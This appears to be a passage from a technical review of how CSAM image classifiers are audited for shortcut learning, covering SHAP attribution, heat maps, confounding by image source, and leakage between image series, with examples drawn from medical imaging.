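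The nudity network may raise false alarms on ordinary family photographs, especially those of girls. *Classifying by Proxy* reports that the network's developer calls it restrictive because it classes some non-pornographic pictures showing cleavage or a lot of bare skin as unsafe. The network may also have learned to treat bare skin differently by gender if most of the pornography it was trained on showed women, but the study does not test this.

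An image's position on the t-SNE plot doesn't show how the trees classified it. t-SNE reduces 256 numbers to two and preserves close neighbours better than larger distances, so the trees could still separate the girls in swimwear from the pornography using the original 256. Counting false alarms among the 215 "seminude" images of children in RCPD's negatives, separately for girls and boys, would test this directly. RCPD has the annotations for this, but the team used only the images and their CSAM labels, and published no breakdown by category.

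Most of RCPD's images with nudity are CSAM, so the nudity features are strong evidence of CSAM in the training data, and the trees are likely to rely on them. If those features place an image of a girl at the beach close to pornography, that error carries into the trees' predictions. Adding accurate age information would not correct it, because the girl really is a child.

### How SHAP values share out the credit

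The scores for single models show which cues are sufficient to predict the label, but not which ones the complete system relies on when it has all seven. To measure that, the team used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. A SHAP value is the part of one prediction that the method credits to one feature. The values for all the features add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction.

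The difficulty in sharing out credit is that a feature's contribution depends on what the model already knows. SHAP deals with this by averaging over every order in which the features could arrive:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i, n is the number of features, and S ranges over every group of features that excludes i. f(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the change in expected output when i is added to S.

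A hypothetical model uses two features, nudity and scene, and its average output is a 40% chance of CSAM. For one image, knowing only the nudity feature raises this to 80%, knowing only the scene raises it to 70%, and knowing both raises it to 84%.

| Order | Credit to nudity | Credit to scene |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nudity first | 40 points | 4 points |
| Scene first | 14 points | 30 points |
| Average, the SHAP value | 27 points | 17 points |

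The two SHAP values add up to 44 points, the difference between 84% and 40%. Scene's value is 17 points, even though scene adds only four once the model has the nudity feature, because the two features largely contain the same information. Deleting the scene feature would therefore hardly change the prediction in this example.

The team calculated SHAP values for the individual numbers in each list and combined them into one importance figure for each model, both in the cross-validation and for the fixed split.

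| Features | Cross-validation, without PCA | Cross-validation, with PCA | Fixed split, without PCA | Fixed split, with PCA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nudity | 0.777 | 0.610 | 0.506 | 0.604 |
| Scene, few-shot | 0.070 | 0.221 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| Age and gender | 0.082 | 0.115 | 0.044 | 0.205 |
| Pose | 0.065 | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.010 |
| Objects | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| Scene, general | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.089 |
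| Skin tone | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Nudity features received more than half of the credit in every run. This is evidence that the ensemble relies on them, which the single-model scores could not provide. Objects and pose received little credit, although each reached more than 80% alone. The likely reason is that they add little once the trees have the nudity features, which probably also indicate whether a person is present and how much of the body is visible.

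SHAP can credit only the numbers that the trees receive, so it can't show what those numbers mean. The 2025 version of the framework shows how misleading the feature names can be. Ernesto and colleagues tested it on legal photographs of disasters from social media, not on CSAM. Volunteers had labelled the photographs by the emotions they felt and by what in the picture had influenced them. The nudity and object features had high SHAP values on most of the questions, and the nudity features had the most influence of all when the task was to predict whether a person's expression, pose or gesture had influenced the viewer.

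Nudity is unlikely to explain people's reactions to floods and wildfires. The nudity network probably gives a good general description of the people in a photograph, so its large share of the credit on RCPD could partly reflect information about age, posture or setting.

### Whether the scene matters more than age

The few-shot scene features scored 82% to 86% and the age features only 52% to 59%. The low age scores reflect how this system represents age, so they don't show that the setting is a better guide to RCPD's label than the age of the people shown. The label depends on age by definition, and the perfect child detector in the calculation above scores 84.6%, about the same as the scene features.

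Part of the problem is that the system enters the same zeros for a landscape, which is never CSAM, as for an image of a child whose face is hidden, which is almost always CSAM in RCPD. In the plots, the officer found that a cluster of images with missing or hard-to-detect faces was mostly CSAM. The trees can't separate these images from landscapes by the age features alone, and because most images without a face are not CSAM, the trees will tend to classify them all as not CSAM.

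RCPD's counts give an estimate of how much accuracy is lost because the age features need a visible face. Suppose those features were perfect for every visible face. The trees would flag the 664 CSAM images that show a child's face and miss the 172 that don't, for a recall of 79%. They would also flag 401 ordinary images of children, for a specificity of 69%. Balanced accuracy would be about 74%, ten points below that of the perfect child detector.

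The real age features scored 15 to 22 points below even that, so the zeros do not fully explain the loss. The trees received 4,096 numbers from inside the network, or 256 after PCA, rather than its estimate of a person's age, and had to learn from fewer than 1,400 training images which of those numbers indicate a child. The officer's inspection suggests that this was difficult, because the age features often grouped pictures of the same person but did not group images consistently by age or gender. Giving the trees the estimated age directly, with a separate marker for "no face found", would be a simple way to test how much of the loss came from this difficulty.

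The scene features probably contain much more than the scene. Coelho and colleagues published attention maps for the few-shot network and describe it as focusing on objects or people. As earlier tests suggested, the network may recognise a child's room partly by the child. The officer's description of the scene plots also fits this reading. The officer described clusters for bedrooms, bathtubs, beaches and outdoor vegetation, but also one for images without people and another for close-ups with little visible context. Those last two reflect how much of the frame a person fills, and detecting a person is enough on its own to reach 69.5% on RCPD.

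The same few-shot network scored only 65.4% on RCPD when Coelho and colleagues gave it five reference images per class. Its features did not change between the two studies, but XGBoost learned which of them go with CSAM from many more labelled RCPD images. The higher score therefore partly measures how well XGBoost learned RCPD's particular mix of images.

The SHAP values do not clearly rank the scene features above the age features either. The few-shot scene features received about twice as much credit as the age features in the cross-validation with PCA, but in the other three runs age received slightly more or the two were practically equal. Age features can receive credit in the full system even though they score poorly alone, because age matters most in images already found to contain nudity. Their credit might also reflect overfitting, since the team calculated the SHAP values for the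 fixed split on the training images, where the trees may have memorised details that don't help with new ones.

### The comparison with DINO

The study included DINO, a network trained for no named task. It learns from unlabelled photographs by making its outputs for small crops match its output for a larger crop of the same picture. The team trained the same kind of decision trees on DINO's features to find out whether using seven models with recognisable purposes reduces accuracy.

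| System | Cross-validation | Test | CSAM found in test, of 156 | False alarms, of 272 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DINO, without PCA | 86.3% | 81.6% | 121 | 39 |
| DINO, with PCA | 87.0% | 86.1% | 135 | 39 |
| All seven models, without PCA | 89.9% | 85.6% | 126 | 26 |
| All seven models, with PCA | 90.0% | 84.5% | 122 | 25 |
| Best combination, with PCA | Not reported | 87.0% | 131 | 27 |

The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published rates. Ernesto and colleagues conclude that the named models do not reduce accuracy, and the figures support this. All seven together did better than DINO in cross-validation, and the results on the test set were close. DINO with PCA found four more CSAM images than the best combination but raised 12 more false alarms. A police force most concerned about missed images might prefer DINO with PCA, although adjusting either system's threshold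 could reverse the order.

The team also considers its system more explainable because, unlike DINO's features, its features have names. The names help, but less than they appear to, because they describe only part of what the features contain. An investigator who learns that "nudity" contributed most to a flag still doesn't know whether the system responded to bare skin, a child's body or something else the nudity network represents.

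DINO's result also weakens the case for the scene as a predictive cue. DINO was not trained to recognise rooms, yet its features predicted the label at least as well as those of the few-shot scene network, although the scores come from different splits of the data. The two networks may also share an origin. Coelho and colleagues based theirs on a method from *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022), which takes networks pretrained on large image collections and trains them further on few-shot tasks. One of the starting networks in that paper was a small vision transformer trained with DINO on ImageNet. Coelho and colleagues also started from a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, but do not specify whether it was trained with DINO.

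A general description of the image was enough for a cross-validation score of 86% to 87%. The few-shot network's 82% to 86% may likewise come mostly from its ImageNet training and little from the rooms. The general scene network, trained only on Places365 photographs, scored 75% to 78%. It is also an older and weaker design, so the gap doesn't prove that the few-shot network's advantage comes from people and objects. But the study's results could all be explained without the room itself being a strong predictor.

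## Heat maps compared with body parts

SHAP values divide the credit for a prediction among the seven models that Ernesto and colleagues combined. Heat maps instead mark the image regions that an explanation method credits for a classifier's output. A map centred on the bed rather than the person suggests a context shortcut. One Polish research team has compared such maps with the body parts that forensic experts consider important. Another has cut the people out of hotline images and classified them separately.

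### How a class activation map works

Most heat maps for image classifiers are class activation maps or variants of them. *Integrating deep learning with microfluidics for biophysical classification* gives the calculation for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, applied to microscope images of red blood cells. The network reaches its answer in three steps:

1. It represents the image as a grid of 7 by 7 cells and computes 2,048 numbers for each cell. Each number is the strength of one learned feature in that part of the image.
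2. It averages each feature over the 49 cells.
3. For each class, it multiplies every average by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant.

The score of class c is therefore:

score(c) = Σₖ w(c, k) · vₖ + b(c), with vₖ = (1/49) · Σᵢⱼ fₖ(i, j)

Here fₖ(i, j) is the strength of feature k in the cell at row i and column j, vₖ is its average, w(c, k) is the weight of feature k for the class, and b(c) is the constant. The class activation map uses the same weights but skips the averaging:

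M(c, i, j) = Σₖ w(c, k) · fₖ(i, j)

The class score exactly equals the map's average plus the constant, so the map shows how much each cell contributes to the score.

In an invented example, a network classifies a photograph of a duck on a pond as "waterbird" or "landbird". The grid has four cells, the network has one feature for birds and one for water, and the constants are zero. The bird feature has a weight of 2 for both labels, and the water feature has a weight of 1 for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird".

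| Cell | Bird feature | Water feature | "Waterbird" map | "Landbird" map |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duck | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Water, left | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Water, right | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Average | 0.75 | 2 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

The network classifies the image as "waterbird", and the heat map for that class peaks on the duck. But the bird feature adds 1.5 to both class scores, so it can't affect the classification. That depends entirely on the water, and if the duck stood on a lawn, the two scores would be equal.

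A classifier that separates CSAM from adult pornography could behave the same way. Bodies would raise the scores of both classes, so the heat map for "CSAM" would peak on a body even if the furniture determined which class scored higher. Subtracting one map from the other would reveal this. In the duck example, the differences are 2 for the duck's cell and 8 and 6 for the water.

The original method works only for networks that end in an averaging step. Grad-CAM, a common variant, takes its weights from gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if a feature became slightly stronger. The general formula in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) can include a final step that sets negative values to zero. With that step, the "landbird" map above would show only the duck, although the water lowered the score.

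### The comparison with anatomy

In a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Forensic and Legal Medicine*, Oronowicz-Jaśkowiak and others examined how a classifier's activation maps related to the body parts that experts consider important. Their collection, ORO-A, has 60,000 images, a quarter of them CSAM. According to Caetano and colleagues, a forensic psychologist, a sexologist and an anthropologist labelled the images on two scales. The sexual maturity rating (SMR) describes the physical changes of puberty, and the COPINE scale describes the severity of the material.

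The interest in explanations came from how Polish courts use experts. *Opis i zastosowanie aplikacji FenrirAI do rozpoznawania treści przedstawiających seksualne wykorzystywanie dzieci* (Oronowicz-Jaśkowiak, 2023) describes the development of FenrirAI, a set of free programs for court experts, law enforcement and researchers. A computing expert extracts files from a seized device but is not qualified to decide whether they show a minor. An anthropologist decides that, and could use a program that reports a stage of physical development and the grounds for its prediction. The project compared several hundred models, trained on images that experts had already assessed, and checked the predictions against anthropological theory.

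Comparing heat maps with body parts is a better starting point than looking at a few maps without guidance, because the experts' knowledge determines in advance where the evidence should be. Caetano and colleagues made this comparison, but they do not report how closely the maps matched the body parts or whether any maps highlighted the background, so their account does not establish that the classifier passed.

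Any overlap figure would also need a baseline. If the relevant body parts fill 60% of a picture, a map spread evenly over the picture would place 60% of its weight on them. An overlap of 65% would then be hardly better than chance, but it would be strong evidence of focus if the body parts filled only 10% of the picture.

Even a heat map focused on the relevant body parts could not show that the classifier had judged age. The SMR scale relies partly on the development of intimate body parts, and a pornography detector would focus on the same regions in pictures of adults. The maps for CSAM and for adult pornography might therefore look alike whether or not the classifier had learned any signs of maturity. The scale that experts use is also inexact. Oronowicz-Jaśkowiak notes that using the SMR scale in CSAM cases is controversial and that anthropologists can only estimate age, since development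 varies with nutrition, living conditions and genes.

Medical researchers have made a similar comparison with legal images. *Fully Automated Deep Learning System for Bone Age Assessment* describes a network that estimates skeletal age from hand X-rays. The team slid a small patch over each X-ray and recorded how much the predicted probability changed when the patch covered each area. The areas that affected the prediction partly matched the bones that specialists examine at each stage. For example, the wrist bones mattered more before puberty than later.

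The bone-age team made maps only for X-rays that the network had classified correctly, which leaves out the errors, where the harm from a shortcut would be most visible. In a CSAM collection, the most informative maps would be those of false alarms, especially ordinary photographs of children at home. If those maps highlighted mainly furniture, investigators could test whether the classifier was relying on it.

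### Whole images and people cut out of them

The second Polish study, *Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024), compared classifiers given different inputs, so its main evidence doesn't depend on heat maps. The researchers worked with the hotline NASK-Dyżurnet, which collects images mainly from reports by internet users. The hotline's experts labelled the images and drew boxes around people and intimate body parts. As with RCPD, the researchers could not see the illegal images and received only aggregated results.

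Their classifiers judge whether an image is sexually explicit, not whether it shows a child. A complete CSAM detector would add a separate age estimator. The fully annotated part of the collection has 7,688 images:

| Label | Images |
|---|---:|
| Sexual activity | 2,203 |
| Sexual posing | 2,715 |
| Neutral | 2,770 |

Of the neutral images, 1,206 (44%) contain nudity or soft erotica, slightly short of the majority the paper describes. Girls account for 45% of the boxes around people and boys for only 3%, so the results are much less informative about images of boys.

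The researchers first trained a network on whole images. They then used a person detector to cut out each person, ran the same network on every cut-out, and gave the image the most serious label that any cut-out received. To measure how much the detector's mistakes affected the results, they repeated the test with the boxes that the experts had drawn.

| Input | Accuracy | F1 score | Sexual activity recognised | Sexual posing recognised |
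|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole image | 90.17% | 0.912 | 72.55% | 81.43% |
| People found by the detector | 89.27% | 0.909 | 74.81% | 78.46% |
| People in the experts' boxes | 89.82% | 0.921 | 79.05% | 80.85% |

Accuracy here covers only the choice between explicit and not explicit. Gutfeter and colleagues suggest that the whole-image network may use some features outside the area people occupy, or that the detector misses important parts of the image. Using the experts' boxes recovers 0.55 of the 0.90 percentage points lost, so the detector seems responsible for more than half of the difference. The remaining 0.35 points amount to about five images in a validation set of roughly 1,540. The experts' boxes had a higher F1 score than the whole image.

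The network had also been trained on whole images and classified the cut-outs without retraining, which would normally lower its accuracy on them. What lies outside the boxes therefore seems almost unnecessary for recognising sexual content in this collection.

The whole-image network may still use the background. If the people and the room indicate the same label, the network could use both but need only one. Many individual labels could also have changed when the surroundings were removed, even though the totals stayed similar, and the published results do not include a count of those changes. The boxes also contain some background, since a rectangle around a person lying on a bed includes much of the bed.

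The surroundings may have added so little because visible intimate body parts already separated most explicit images from neutral ones. The experts drew boxes around such parts in 94% of the explicit images and 9% of the neutral ones. A program that flagged every image with such a box would be right about 93% of the time, more often than the trained network. The result may not extend to the part of CSAM classification that depends on age, which is harder to judge, even for experts.

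### A bed among the false alarms

An early version of the network, trained only on the annotated hotline images, made mistakes that point more directly to shortcuts. Gutfeter and colleagues tested it on COCO, a public dataset of everyday photographs, and could look at the errors because those images are legal. The network tended to wrongly flag pictures of people with food or other objects near their mouths, and pictures that showed people and a bed. It also wrongly flagged some close-ups of hands.

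The team blamed the small number of neutral images in the training data. Pretraining on more varied images, including COCO, raised accuracy on COCO's test images from 98.4% to 99.2%, halving the error rate. The examples the team had picked out no longer caused false alarms. These results support the team's explanation, although the network had by then trained on pictures from the same dataset.

The paper does not report how many errors involved beds or the false alarm rate on other bedroom photographs. People near beds are also often lying down, so posture could have caused some of the errors. Still, the finding links beds to errors by a classifier trained on such material, whereas the RCPD statistics only describe the images.

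The errors with food and hands involve the person or something touching the person, so a heat map of such an error would probably centre on a face or a hand. Someone checking whether the map fell on a human body would count it as correct. Cutting out the people would not remove these cues either.

Adding adult pornography did not make up for the scarcity of data. When Gutfeter and colleagues trained a network only on COCO and a public set of adult pornography, its accuracy on the hotline images was 71%, compared with 89.6% for a network trained on the hotline images themselves. They point to different definitions of sexual content and to the many video frames in the public set that are not clearly explicit on their own. Differences in how the two collections were compiled could also have contributed, but the test did not isolate them.

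### Attention modules

Some networks contain attention modules, which produce their own maps. One example is AttM-CNN, a CSAM detector that Gangwar and others published in 2021. Gutfeter and colleagues describe it as combining the outputs of two submodels, one that detects children and one that detects pornographic content. It was tested on Test-Set-CSA, where only 0.2% of the images are CSAM.

An attention module gives some features or regions more weight before the network classifies the image. It learns these weights to reduce errors on the training data, so if a piece of furniture predicts the label there, the module can learn to emphasise the furniture. The presence of an attention module therefore doesn't show that the network emphasises the right things, just as attention over scene graphs did not show what ASGRA relied on. An audit would have to compare the weights with annotated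 people and objects, then check that changing the emphasised regions changes the prediction.

### Tests with known shortcuts

Researchers can check heat maps by training networks on data with a planted shortcut. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Attention IoU* using Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. They varied how often the bird matched its background in training, from 50%, where the background gives no information about the label, to 100%, where it predicts the label perfectly. They trained 20 networks at each level and measured how well the Grad-CAM maps fitted the bird's outline.

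Their score compares a heat map with a mask, an image that marks the true location of the object. Both are first scaled so that their values add up to 1. If P is the value of the scaled map in a cell and Q the value of the scaled mask, the score is:

Σ P · Q / Σ ((P + Q) / 2)²

The sums cover all cells. The score is 1 if the map and the mask are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. As the background became more predictive, the average score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 81% to 21%. These are relative declines of 42% and 74%, although Serianni and colleagues regard them as almost exactly proportional. The maps showed the growing reliance on the background but understated how much it reduced accuracy.

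The score also has no natural threshold. Networks that could gain nothing from the background scored only 0.72, and those trained with a perfect background cue scored well above 0. The "waterbird" map of the duck would score 0.84, although the network's choice depended entirely on water. An auditor would need comparison networks with known shortcuts to judge whether a score is good or bad, and published work on CSAM includes none.

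Serianni and colleagues also acknowledge that a heat map shows where the evidence is but not its shape, colour or texture, so it cannot distinguish two features in the same place. In *celldeath*, a study of a network that recognises dying cells in microscope images, the maps correctly fell on the cells but did not show which of the cells' characteristics had supported the decision. Age, nudity and skin tone also occupy the same part of a photograph, so a map cannot show which of them a classifier used.

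*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a test with a more local cue. A network learned to associate a white square in the corner with the label "automobile". On images with the square, Grad-CAM peaked in that corner 100% of the time, and a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect the output, 96% of the time. On images without the square, they still peaked there 92% and 56% of the time, respectively.

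The textbook counts the 92% in Grad-CAM's favour because the heat maps reveal the network's dependence on the corner even when the square is missing. This is useful for auditing the network as a whole, but it misleads an investigator who wants to know why the network flagged a particular image, because the map highlights a corner with nothing in it.

### When the background is highlighted

Heat maps can also raise unjustified suspicion that a classifier relies on the background. Each cell in a 7 by 7 grid covers about 2% of the image, and its features also draw on the area around it. A highlighted cell beside a person may therefore contain information about the person.

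Even when a classifier does use the surroundings, that isn't always a fault. The forensic analysts Kloess and colleagues studied judged people's size by comparing them with chairs, and a heat map that highlights a chair could in principle reflect a similar comparison. But a classifier that had only learned to associate chairs with CSAM could produce the same map.

This ambiguity arose in a medical study. *Development and validation of a novel prognostic model for predicting AMD progression* used photographs of the retina to predict the progression of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. The heat maps usually highlighted drusen, the deposits that doctors look for. In blurred photographs where drusen were hard to see, the network seemed to use only the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers took this to confirm earlier findings that the optic disc matters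 in the disease. That may be right, but the network could instead have relied on an incidental difference between patients, and the heat map can't show which explanation is correct.

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found ImageNet classes that networks still recognise in the background after the object has been hidden. One is "basketball", apparently because of the players and the court. Recognising the class this way is useful to someone searching for pictures of games, but it is a mistake if the person needs to know whether a ball is present.

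### Maps as a screening step

The best argument for heat maps is that they suggest what to test next. *Seeing Why* (2026) gives an example from experimental quantum and optical classifiers, though it used exact evidence maps instead of class activation maps. For pictures of leopards, the evidence ran along the top edge. The team measured the pixels there and found a dark row with an average brightness of 50, compared with 88 one row lower and 150 along the top of other pictures. In half of the leopard pictures, at least 89% of the net evidence lay in a narrow border covering 23% of the area. Trimming 4% from each side removed the dark frame.

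The map alone would not have been convincing without the brightness measurements, which explained it, and the comparison of 89% with 23%, which showed that the concentration was far greater than the size of the border would produce. The team first noticed the problem in its test pictures and reports that it kept using the same test set. It later found the same dark edge in the training pictures.

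Police staff could take similar measurements without showing anyone an image. A program could calculate what share of each heat map falls inside RCPD's boxes around people and body parts, and compare it with the share of the image that the boxes cover. It could then return only averages for CSAM, adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. If a large share of the heat map fell outside the boxes, that would justify a closer look, particularly if it happened mostly in the false alarms.

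Averages over whole categories could miss a shortcut that affects only a few images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) proposes a finer summary, in which software divides each image into meaningful segments, such as a bed or a wall, and records the average heat-map value for each in a table. In tests on legal images, these tables revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images and barely affected accuracy. A similar table for a police collection could show whether beds receive unusually high values, provided that the software recognises beds reliably in this material.

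An unusual value would still need an intervention to confirm it, such as the tests in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that give a network only the object or only the suspected shortcut. A normal value would be weaker reassurance, because some cues have no specific location. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers, 2025) criticises the usual practice of inspecting maps one image at a time because it assumes that people can see the cue. The paper proposes a statistical audit across many maps instead, and mentions medical networks that had learned to recognise the type of scanner. Compression or sensor noise can cover the whole photograph, including the person, so a classifier could rely on it while its heat map stays on the body.

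## Image quality, camera traces and repeated people or rooms

The Brazilian and Polish teams have not tested whether their classifiers respond to blur, compression, resolution or camera sensor noise. One reason to suspect that CSAM classifiers do is the way researchers assemble the image collections. Another is that several teams have measured the same problem directly in medical imaging.

Researchers know little about whether CSAM differs from other images in quality. The published quality scores for RCPD do not separate CSAM from the rest, and the pose software's slightly lower confidence on RCPD's CSAM images could have causes other than image quality. The CSAM that Vitorino (2016) selected from seized drives for *Detecção de pornografia infantil em imagens através de técnicas de aprendizado profundo* included professional photographs as well as badly lit or blurred home pictures, so it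 was not all of poor quality.

Gutfeter and colleagues noticed that a related program, their detector of intimate body parts, sometimes misidentified armpits, lips or fingers as intimate parts, especially in low-quality photographs. The poor quality hid the features that the detector was meant to use, whereas a classifier that had learned a shortcut would treat poor quality itself as a sign of CSAM.

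### How an image's source can replace its label

A classifier can exploit image quality even when CSAM is no lower in quality than other images, if the two classes came from different sources. For example, a team might take its CSAM from seized drives and download the other images from public websites. The websites resize and compress pictures in their own ways, while the files on the drives carry traces of other cameras, programs and decades. The classifier can then separate CSAM from the other images using any trace that distinguishes the drives from the websites.

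Networks usually receive a small copy of the image, often 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a photograph removes much of the fine sensor noise, and the network never receives the file type. But the original resolution can still affect how sharp the copy looks. The images in Vitorino's collection range from 10 thousand to 10 million pixels. A square photograph of 10 million pixels shrinks about fourteenfold on each side and looks sharp, while one of 10 thousand pixels is enlarged to more than twice its width and looks blurred.

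If all the CSAM in a collection comes from the police and everything else comes from the web, a program that recognises only the source can reach 100% balanced accuracy. Ulges and Stahl's 2011 collection has this structure, and Schulze and others followed a similar protocol in 2014. Caetano and colleagues describe both collections and mention no control for source.

Adding adult pornography to the negatives does not solve this problem, because the pornography also comes from the web. It does help show what the classifiers used. Ulges and Stahl found that adult pornography was harder to separate from CSAM than everyday pictures were. A classifier that relied only on a general difference between police files and web files should have separated both equally well, so theirs must have used content to some extent, unless pornography websites process images in a way that makes them resemble the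 seized files.

Caetano and colleagues list RCPD among the later collections that supplement police-held CSAM with images from other sources. This makes it more likely that many of RCPD's negatives came from outside police casework, although the police tool LED recognised some of them as known files. Nobody has published how many came from each source, so it is impossible to calculate how well an image's source alone would predict its RCPD label.

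### When both classes come from the same folders

Vitorino's collection comes closest to controlling for image source. The Federal Police in the Brazilian state of Paraná keep an image bank drawn from seized-drive folders that contained at least some CSAM. Vitorino selected 33,723 CSAM images and 25,248 others from it, sometimes taking both kinds from the same photo set. Images from the same set may share a person, a room and a camera, and differ only in the content that makes one of them CSAM.

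A network trained on these images reached a balanced accuracy of 86.1%. It could not have relied on differences between police files and web files, because the collection had no web files. This is the best available evidence that a CSAM classifier can do fairly well without that cue.

The control is only partial, because the folders may contain different proportions of CSAM. For example, suppose there were two folders of 1,000 images each, one with 900 CSAM images and the other with 300. A program that flagged everything in the first folder would find 900 of the 1,200 CSAM images, a recall of 75%, and clear 700 of the 800 other images, a specificity of 87.5%. Its balanced accuracy would be about 81%, without using any information about content. If both folders were 60% CSAM, the same rule would score 50%. Vitorino kept the overall proportions of the two classes equal in training and test,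 but describes no balancing by folder.

Vitorino also tried adding 20,100 everyday photographs from COCO to the training negatives. This introduced a difference in source that using only police images had avoided. If the network had learned to recognise harmless images by the peculiarities of COCO, it should have become worse at recognising the harmless images in the test set, all of which came from seized drives. The published balanced accuracy and F2 score (which combines precision and recall) correspond to a slight rise in specificity, from about 85% to 86%, and a fall in recall, from about 88% to 87%. The thesis also gives a specificity of 97%, which is inconsistent with those two scores. With either specificity figure, the experiment gives no sign that the network learned to recognise COCO.

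The Polish hotline's collection has a similar advantage, since its explicit and neutral images both come mainly from internet users' reports. Accuracy was 89.6% when the classifier was trained on the hotline's images without pretraining, and 87.5% when it was first pretrained on COCO and adult pornography. When Gutfeter and colleagues added the hotline's coarsely labelled images to the pretraining, accuracy rose to 90.2%. Differences in image processing are only one possible reason why outside images helped less than images from the same source.

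### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

The best measurement of source confounding comes from chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University's network.

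A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The hospital also predicted the diagnosis. The team measured predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia receives a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Ranking the images only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. According to the published counts, about 91% of the pneumonia images in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. If we randomly pair an image with pneumonia and one without, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from NIH, and the hospital rule ranks these pairs correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and a coin toss ranks half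 of these correctly, which brings the total to about 0.86.

Zech and colleagues then trained a network to detect pneumonia on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH, and tested it on new patients:

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---:|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

Recognising the hospital does not help when all the test images come from one hospital, and the score there fell well below 0.931. The network did about as well at Indiana as at Mount Sinai, so the Indiana result does not show that it fails elsewhere. The network had evidently learned something about pneumonia, but the combined test exaggerated how much. The Indiana score is uncertain because only 39 images there had pneumonia, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

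These scores alone do not prove that the network relied on which hospital an image came from, but a further experiment comes much closer to proof because it changed only how strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis. The team assembled groups of 10,000 Mount Sinai and 10,000 NIH patients, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network performed about as well in Indiana as on the combined test. When the team made pneumonia roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the score on the combined test rose but the Indiana score did not.

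Zech and colleagues made activation maps for a network that recognised NIH X-rays, and found that many separate regions of the images contributed to its answer. The letters that mark the left or right side of the body were especially influential. Cropping out those letters would have removed the most conspicuous cue to the hospital but left many others.

Later studies of COVID-19 found similar gaps. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Networks trained on a dataset from a single region also did well on new images from that dataset and poorly elsewhere, although the researchers had expected such a dataset to be less prone to this problem. They recommend routinely reporting details of patients, hospitals and image processing. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021),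 in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that accuracy was high on X-rays from familiar sources but poor on those from elsewhere. They point to differences in X-ray machines and in how patients were positioned.

Testing on another source has since become a standard recommendation in this field. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* explains that researchers often overlook the problem because their test images come from the same population as their training images. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* tests models on images from an independent British hospital and a Spanish one. It also relabels the British hospital's images so that other kinds of pneumonia count as positive, which changes the task without changing the hospital.

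The link between source and label is stronger in collections like Ulges and Stahl's than in the X-ray data, since none of their CSAM comes from the web. But X-rays are much more uniform than photographs, so small differences between machines may stand out more. A police force could measure how visible the source is in photographs by training a network to separate legal pictures found on seized drives from legal pictures downloaded from websites. Neither group contains CSAM, so the network could not succeed by recognising it. The police would need to match the subjects of the two groups, or the network might just separate family photographs from landscapes.

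### Classifying patches with nothing in them

Another test is to cut out a blank part of each image, such as plain background, and train a network to predict the label from that patch alone. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (Erukude, 2025) recommends this test for finding biased datasets. If the network beats chance on new images, something other than the intended subject predicts the label. This doesn't show that a classifier trained on whole images relies on the same information.

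Many CSAM images would be unsuitable for the test. A close-up may have no blank background, and a patch of bedroom wall differs from a patch of sky for reasons unrelated to the camera. The police could rule out differences between indoors and outdoors by comparing only patches of indoor walls, but a positive result might still reflect paint or lighting.

For images without a blank area, Erukude proposes cutting the image into tiles and shuffling them, or applying mathematical transforms and filters. In tests on six datasets, the transforms and filters helped distinguish contextual information from background noise. Shuffling breaks up objects and the layout of a room but leaves fine texture intact, so a classifier that still works on shuffled tiles doesn't need the layout. That result would be hard to interpret for CSAM, because bare skin is also visible in small tiles, and a classifier that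 responded to skin would still work on shuffled tiles.

Neither Gutfeter and colleagues nor Ernesto and colleagues report a test of this kind.

### Series of images in training and test

Abuse images often belong to series that show the same victim in the same room and were taken with the same camera. If a team randomly assigns individual images to the training and test sets, it will split these series between the two. This causes what researchers call leakage, where the classifier can label a test image correctly because it resembles a training image, without relying on age or sexual content.

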